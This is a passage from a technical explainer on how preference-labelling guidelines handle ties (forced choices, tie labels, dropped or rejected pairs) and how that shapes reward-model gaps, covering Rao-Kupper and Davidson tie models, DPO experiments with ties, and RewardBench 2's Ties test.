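| 60% | 0.41 | −0.85 |
| 40% | −0.41 | −1.39 |

If raters were attentive, the two guidelines would produce reward models that rank A and B in opposite orders. If only 40% of raters noticed the error, both reward models would score B higher, and a researcher who compared only their rankings could wrongly conclude that the guideline makes no difference.

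## When two answers are equally good or equally bad

C and D both give the right dates for the Great Fire of London, C in a sentence and D in a short list. Neither contains an error, and most readers would find them equally easy to use. Pairs like this are common. In the correctness-first audit, for example, annotators recorded ties for more than a third of the pairs.

A guideline can require the rater to pick a winner or allow a tie. If both answers are bad, it can also let the rater reject both. The developer then decides whether to train on the label or drop the pair. Each of these choices is defensible, but they can produce very different reward models even when the raters hold the same opinions.

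### Forcing a choice

Lambert's instructions for Hugging Face use an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters have to turn a tie into a slight preference. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also left out a midpoint for HelpSteer3-Preference. Their raters choose from six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The mildest grade, "slightly better", covers differences that are minor or a matter of taste. A rater who considers two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, or use their own judgement in the "unlikely circumstances" that the lengths are the same. A tie between C and D would come down to the rater's judgement, because both have twelve words.

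The best argument for forcing a choice is that raters often have a preference too small to show up anywhere else, as HelpSteer2's raters did for many pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A tie button would also let tired raters avoid deciding. If raters with no preference choose at random, their labels should cancel out.

Random labels cancel out on average. If half the labels favour C and half favour D, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of zero. With $n$ random labels, the best-fitting gap typically differs from zero by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.63 for ten. No dataset has 100 labels for C against D, but a large one has many pairs that compare a list with a sentence, and the reward model learns from all of them together.

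People with nothing else to go on may not choose at random, though. If 80% of raters pick the list, the best-fitting gap is

$$g = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

and all of it is for formatting. The reward model would learn the same gap for the right year in the conflict pair if 80% of raters noticed the error and the rest chose B for its writing. The policy then magnifies the preference, as it does with the conflict pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the list by $4^{10}$, or just over a million, although one rater in five chose the sentence.

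Giving slight preferences less weight does not fix this by itself. Suppose "slightly better" counts a third as much as "much better" in training. If all the labels comparing lists with sentences are slight ones, the lower weight applies equally to both sides of the 80–20 split, and the best-fit reward gap is still 1.39. The lower weight helps only when the reward model cannot fit both these pairs and others well.

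With NVIDIA's length rule, an auditor can at least tell which way raters break ties, and the lean towards brevity may offset the preference for long answers found in so much preference data. But the labels still record a preference that the raters did not have. If nine raters in ten see a tie and follow the rule, and the tenth prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns a gap of 2.20 in favour of the shorter one, because the labels are the same as if nine in ten had actually preferred it.

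The guidelines also let raters use a typo to choose between two answers that otherwise look equal, so even a harmless misspelling can produce a large gap.

### How HelpSteer3 ends up with zeros

HelpSteer3 raters can't give a pair a score of 0, but some pairs in the dataset have an overall score of 0 because Wang and colleagues average the three scores they keep and round the result. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues publish these pairs but don't train on them.

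Pairs with a zero, or "about equal", are exactly those on which the three remaining raters disagreed about the winner. The scale has no zero, and the two-point limit on disagreement allows opposing scores only if they are −1 and 1. When the raters disagree about the winner, their scores therefore average 0.33 or −0.33, which becomes a zero. When they agree, the average is at least 1 in one direction. So the reward model trains only on pairs for which all three chose the same answer.

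If three raters consider a pair tied and follow the length rule by picking the shorter answer, the pair goes into training as a unanimous preference for that answer. If they weakly prefer different answers, the pair is left out. A developer who wanted to exclude ties would want the opposite.

How often raters report a close result also depends on who manages them. Scale AI's annotators labeled the general, science and programming prompts, and their labels peaked near −2 and 2. Annotators from a company called Translated labeled the multilingual prompts, and their labels peaked near 0. The standard deviation was 1.70 for the multilingual labels and between 1.92 and 2.06 for the other three groups.

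Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the answers differed less. But the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels peaked near −2 and 2, which counts against the second explanation. Still, bad code may be easier to tell from good code than one French paragraph is from another.

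The cause matters to anyone who filters pairs by preference strength. A developer who kept only the pairs marked "better" or "much better" would lose more of the multilingual data, possibly because of how one company instructs its staff.

### Recording a tie

OpenAI encouraged the InstructGPT contractors to record a tie when two outputs seemed similar in quality. This is useful mainly because the label then accurately records the rater's judgment. If a rater sees no difference between C and D, a tie also gives the reward model some evidence that a list and a sentence can be equal in quality.

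The simplest way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, code ties this way for Ekphrasis, a benchmark in which a judge compares language models' written plans for images. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as ½. In reward-model training, the loss for a tie would be

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g)$$

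which is lowest at $g = 0$. If the reward model currently gives the list a lead of 1.39, it expects the list to win 80% of the time, and the tie pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A coin flip between C and D has the same effect on average, so half a win each gives the same result with less noise.

Luo and colleagues code ties as halves but use them only for diagnostics, leaving them out of the Bradley-Terry fit behind their main ranking. This loses some information about how far apart the models are. If two models tie in 90 of 100 comparisons and split the rest 8–2, removing the ties makes them look as far apart as two models that split 100 comparisons 80–20.

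A tie also doesn't show why the rater chose it. The rater may have missed an error or pressed the quickest button. A guideline could allow a tie only when the rater can't name any difference that would matter to the user. A rater could then justify a win for D with "The dates are easier to copy from a list" but not with "I like lists." Raters would have to write a reason for every win, which takes time, but an auditor could check the reasons.

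### Dropping the pair

OpenAI encouraged ties but dropped the tied pairs when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, and the model can't learn from a tied pair which answer is better.

Some developers drop close pairs as well as exact ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. For direct preference optimization of Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better" than the other and discarded pairs of similar answers. For Qwen2, Alibaba had a reward model choose the best and worst of several answers to each prompt. Both methods leave pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality, so the label is less likely to be an accident.

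Dropping ties makes the remaining preferences look more widespread than they are. Suppose 100 raters compare C and D. Fifty see no difference, 40 prefer the list and 10 prefer the sentence. Once the developer drops the 50 ties, the list wins 80% of the remaining comparisons, and the reward model learns the same gap of 1.39 as if 80 of the 100 raters had preferred the list.

Dropping close pairs removes comparisons about small errors as well as matters of taste. Raters might mark the version of B that gives the fire's end date as a day too early as only slightly worse than a version with the right date. A filter that keeps only clear wins would then discard the pair, and the reward model would have to learn about single wrong dates from other data.

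### Rejecting both answers

When B is compared with a clumsily written answer that also wrongly gives 1665, a forced choice rewards B for its prose. A tie moves the two rewards closer together. This does no harm, but the formula uses only the gap between the rewards, so the model doesn't learn that both answers are wrong.

HelpSteer3's guidelines tell raters to use a "neither response is valid" label when neither answer follows the instructions or is correct. Both answers must also have a helpfulness score of 1 or 2 out of 5. Raters should save the label for egregious problems, and pick a winner when both answers do what the user asked without a critical error. Two answers that give the wrong year for the fire seem to qualify, since the user asked for the year. But a rater who gives B a 3 because its other claims are right would have to pick a winner, which would be B.

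In HelpSteer3, a single "neither" vote removes the pair from the dataset. If each of three raters independently has a 20% chance of noticing that both years are wrong and voting "neither", the pair will be removed 49% of the time. When only one answer contains an error and only one rater spots it, the filter may discard that rater's judgement as an outlier. An attentive rater therefore has more influence over errors that both answers share, but a careless rater can also remove a good pair.

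Rejecting both answers keeps the more polished one from winning by default, but two bad answers are seldom equally bad. A proof with one arithmetic slip is closer to being right than a page of nonsense. For a problem that the model rarely solves, most of the available pairs may be two wrong answers like these, and a forced choice would reward the one closer to being right.

A developer can keep some of the value of rejected answers by putting them in new pairs. For example, B can be compared with C, and C should win. Chen and colleagues also mention KTO, a training method that doesn't need answers to come in pairs. A method like that can use "this answer is bad" as a label by itself.

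### Formulas with a third outcome

Chen and colleagues used two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for ties, one published by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and the other by Davidson in 1970. In the versions below, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are.

The Rao-Kupper model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B} + \nu e^{r_A})}$$

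with $\nu$ at least 1. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will declare a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. The threshold is $\ln \nu$, and the chance that A wins is $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \ln\nu)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap reduced by that amount. If the answers have equal rewards, the tie probability simplifies to $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3, so equal answers tie half the time.

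The Davidson model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

with $\nu$ at least 0. For equal answers the tie probability is $\nu/(1 + \nu)$, which is one half at Chen and colleagues' setting of 1. The factor of 2 is part of their version. Without it, the same model would need $\nu = 2$, so a value of $\nu$ means little unless the formula comes with it.

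The two models give the same probabilities when two answers have equal rewards, but different probabilities when the rewards differ. The percentages below are the chances that the answer with the higher reward wins, ties or loses.

| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper ($\nu = 3$) | Davidson ($\nu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / – / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1.39 | 80 / – / 20 | 57 / 35 / 8 | 44 / 44 / 11 |
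| 3 | 95 / – / 5 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 67 / 30 / 3 |

Davidson wanted his model to keep the same ratio of wins to losses as the Bradley-Terry model. At a gap of 1.39, the ratio is four to one in both models and more than seven to one in the Rao-Kupper model.

At $\nu = 1$, Davidson's model has a simpler form. The three probabilities for a gap $g$ become

$$\sigma(g/2)^2, \qquad 2\,\sigma(g/2)\,\sigma(-g/2), \qquad \sigma(-g/2)^2$$

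for a win, a tie and a loss. This is what would happen if two independent judges each chose by the Bradley-Terry formula with half the gap, and a split decision counted as a tie. Training with it is equivalent to training the ordinary formula with half a win for each tied answer, apart from the scale of the rewards.

### The same raters under different rules

The 100 raters who compared C and D can show how much these choices matter. Forty prefer the list, 10 prefer the sentence, and 50 are undecided. The choices differ only in how they treat the undecided 50.

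| What happens to the undecided 50 | Gap in favour of the list |
|---|---|
| They must choose, and do so at random | 0.62 |
| They must choose, and 80% pick the list | 1.39 |
| They must choose, and all pick C because it has fewer characters | −0.41 |
| They record ties, which count as half a win each | 0.62 |
| They record ties, which the developer drops | 1.39 |
| They record ties, and training uses Rao-Kupper ($\nu = 3$) | 0.78 |
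| They record ties, and training uses Davidson ($\nu = 1$) | 1.24 |

The reported preference for lists can be strong, moderate or reversed depending on how ties are handled, even if no rater changes their mind. Dropping ties distorts the result as much as forcing a choice when undecided raters lean heavily towards lists.

Some of the differences are only in scale. Davidson's 1.24 is exactly twice the 0.62 from half wins, and the two models make matching predictions. But policy training uses the reward itself, so a developer who switched from half wins to Davidson's formula without changing $\beta$ would push the policy towards lists twice as hard.

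All the rules that treat the 50 evenly still leave a gap, because the other raters do lean towards the list. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even a gap of 0.62 multiplies the odds of a list by nearly 500. A tie label can keep indifferent raters from adding to a formatting habit, but it can't keep the majority's preference from outweighing the minority's.

### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested whether ties are worth keeping in DPO training. They needed both pairs with a clear winner and tied pairs, for translation and for summarising Reddit posts.

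For translation, the model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed the clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. For summaries, the researchers trained a DPO model on an existing dataset of human preferences and treated each prompt's pair with the smallest reward gap as tied. These ties made up 15.3% of the pairs.

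They first added the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO. DPO requires a winner in each pair, so they picked the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score. Performance got worse on both tasks. The best systems were all trained on clear pairs alone, which supports developers who drop ties when they use ordinary DPO.

The models trained with ties also stayed closer to the starting model. This follows from the formula for the ideal policy. If the true chance of preferring either answer is 50%, the odds multiplier is $(0.5/0.5)^{1/\beta}$, or 1, so the policy should keep the starting model's odds between the two answers. In the translation experiments, half the data consisted of ties, which in effect trained the model to leave those odds unchanged.

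The researchers then labelled the same pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with Rao-Kupper or Davidson. The loss of performance disappeared, and both versions performed about as well as DPO on clear pairs alone while changing less from the starting model.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers measured the reward gaps on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs of translations that were not in the training data. These are the results for $\beta = 0.1$, with standard deviations in brackets.

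| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO, tied pairs included with a winner | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper, ties labelled | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson, ties labelled | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

Ordinary DPO gave tied pairs an average gap near zero, but the standard deviation of 13.2 means that it strongly preferred one translation in most of them, and these preferences cancelled out in the average. A model trained only on clear winners will pick a clear winner in C and D too. When the researchers used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new pairs into wins and ties, the DPO model correctly identified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the ties. The model trained with Rao-Kupper identified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties.

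The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new formulas from that of the new labels. At the researchers' setting, Davidson's model amounts to ordinary DPO with half a win for each tied answer and half the value of $\beta$, so its success may come entirely from labeling ties as ties. Chen and colleagues compared it with DPO in which every tied pair had an arbitrary winner, but did not directly test DPO with half wins. A developer who wants to train on ties may not need a new formula.

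No person judged these pairs to be tied, either. For translation, the researchers used BLEURT both to pick the ties and to measure the results, and two translations with nearly equal scores could still differ in a way that a reader would notice. Chen and colleagues said that no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties existed at the time, since guidelines usually excluded ties. The models were also small, and the researchers did not tune $\nu$, so a better fit to real raters might strengthen or weaken the findings.

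### Does leaving out ties distort the rewards?

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) studied forced choices. They assumed that raters follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button and choose at random when they see a tie. A reward model trained with the ordinary formula then learns too small a gap between the two answers' rewards.

Take a true gap of 1.39 with $\nu = 3$. Left to themselves, raters would choose the better answer 57.1% of the time and record a tie 35.2% of the time. If they have to choose, half the ties go to the better answer, which then wins 74.7% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a gap of 1.08. In general, the learned gap $\hat{g}$ and the true gap $g$ have the relation

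$$\hat{g} = g + \ln\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)e^{-g}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-g}}$$

The second term always moves the gap towards zero, by at most $\ln\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$. This limit is 0.51 when $\nu$ is 3 and 0.96 when $\nu$ is 5.

Calling this a bias assumes that the Rao-Kupper scale is the true one, because the gap of 1.08 predicts the forced choices well. The result also assumes that undecided raters choose at random. If 80% of them favour lists, the ordinary formula can give too large a gap in the list's favour, and this correction would not reveal the error.

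Liu and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment. In a simulation where they knew the true rewards, a model trained with ties estimated the gaps between those rewards more accurately than one trained on forced choices, and its advantage grew as ties became more common.

They then built the correction into DPO and trained on Anthropic's preference data, which has no ties. They describe the method as a variant of the adaptive margin used for Meta's Llama 2, which varies the lead the winner needs from pair to pair. With a very small model, Pythia-160M, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with $\nu$ at 5. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

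The theory doesn't obviously explain that rise in accuracy. According to the formula, forced choices shrink the gaps but never reverse them, so a well-trained model should pick the same winners with or without the correction. The gain may come from how the altered loss affected a short training run on a tiny model.

The third experiment required labelled ties. The researchers had none from human annotators, which they acknowledged as the study's main limitation, so they asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two answers in each Anthropic pair were "equally good". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (about 2.2%). Human annotators elsewhere recorded far more ties, though on different tasks. The wording may also have excluded pairs in which both answers were bad, since a judge could reasonably say that two useless replies are not "equally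 good".

Because the data had so few ties, the researchers varied the share of ties in the training set instead of using the whole dataset. The model trained with ties did better against ordinary DPO as that share rose, and it won well over half of the comparisons when every training pair was a tie.

That last result is weaker than it looks. DPO normally begins with a policy identical to the reference model, so every reward gap starts at zero, where the loss for a tie is lowest. Training only on ties therefore leaves the model essentially unchanged. If Liu and colleagues trained in the usual way, they were comparing the starting model with one trained to pick winners in pairs that a judge had called equal. The starting model's better result suggests that arbitrary labels do damage, but it doesn't show that the tie labels taught the model anything.

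The more persuasive evidence is the comparison with a mixture of ties and clear wins. When Llama 3 labelled the ties and Qwen2 judged the results, the tie-trained model did better whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. When the roles were reversed, the tie-trained model did slightly worse, and the researchers suspected that Qwen2 had labelled too many ties.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

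A developer can also test whether a finished reward model treats equal answers equally. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts for this purpose among its 1,865. One of them is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

To score well, a reward model must give every right answer a higher reward than every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest rewards for right answers. The model can therefore give "red" a slightly higher reward than "green" when both are right, as long as wrong answers fall below them by a larger margin.

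Suppose a reward model gives C a reward of 2.0, D a reward of 3.4 and a version of C with the year 1665 a reward of 1.2. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, so the first condition holds. But the right answers differ by 1.4, while C scores only 0.8 above the wrong answer. The model fails the second condition because the list raises the reward more than the correct year does.

Malik and colleagues included the second condition so that training would push a policy harder towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them.

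These scores, out of 100, come from their 2025 results, and newer models may do better.

| Model | Average over all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B version (LLM judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B version (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| Databricks PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 |
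| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average score trails the leader on ties by more than nine points, so a model that is good at picking the better of two answers may still favor one when neither is better.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, using only pairs with a winner. The figures are Ties scores for the best model they found with each combination.

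| Starting model | Tulu preference data | Skywork preference data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

A reward model can evidently score well here without being trained on tie labels. More varied preference data helped every starting model, by three to 25 points, but the researchers don't explain why Qwen gained so much. Training on explicit ties might help further, but they didn't try it.

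When Malik and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate each answer from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers the same number. Elsewhere in the benchmark this lowers their scores, since a right answer that shares the top rating with one wrong answer earns only half a point. But this test rewards identical ratings for equally correct answers, such as the seven colours of the rainbow, so a coarse scale may inflate the score of a judge that still separates right from wrong.

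The rainbow question tests answers with different content, whereas C and D have the same content in different formats. A model could give "red" and "green" similar rewards but still give much higher rewards to answers with bullet points. Applying the Ties conditions to RM-Bench's answers, which vary in both style and correctness, would show whether format affects the reward more than correctness does.
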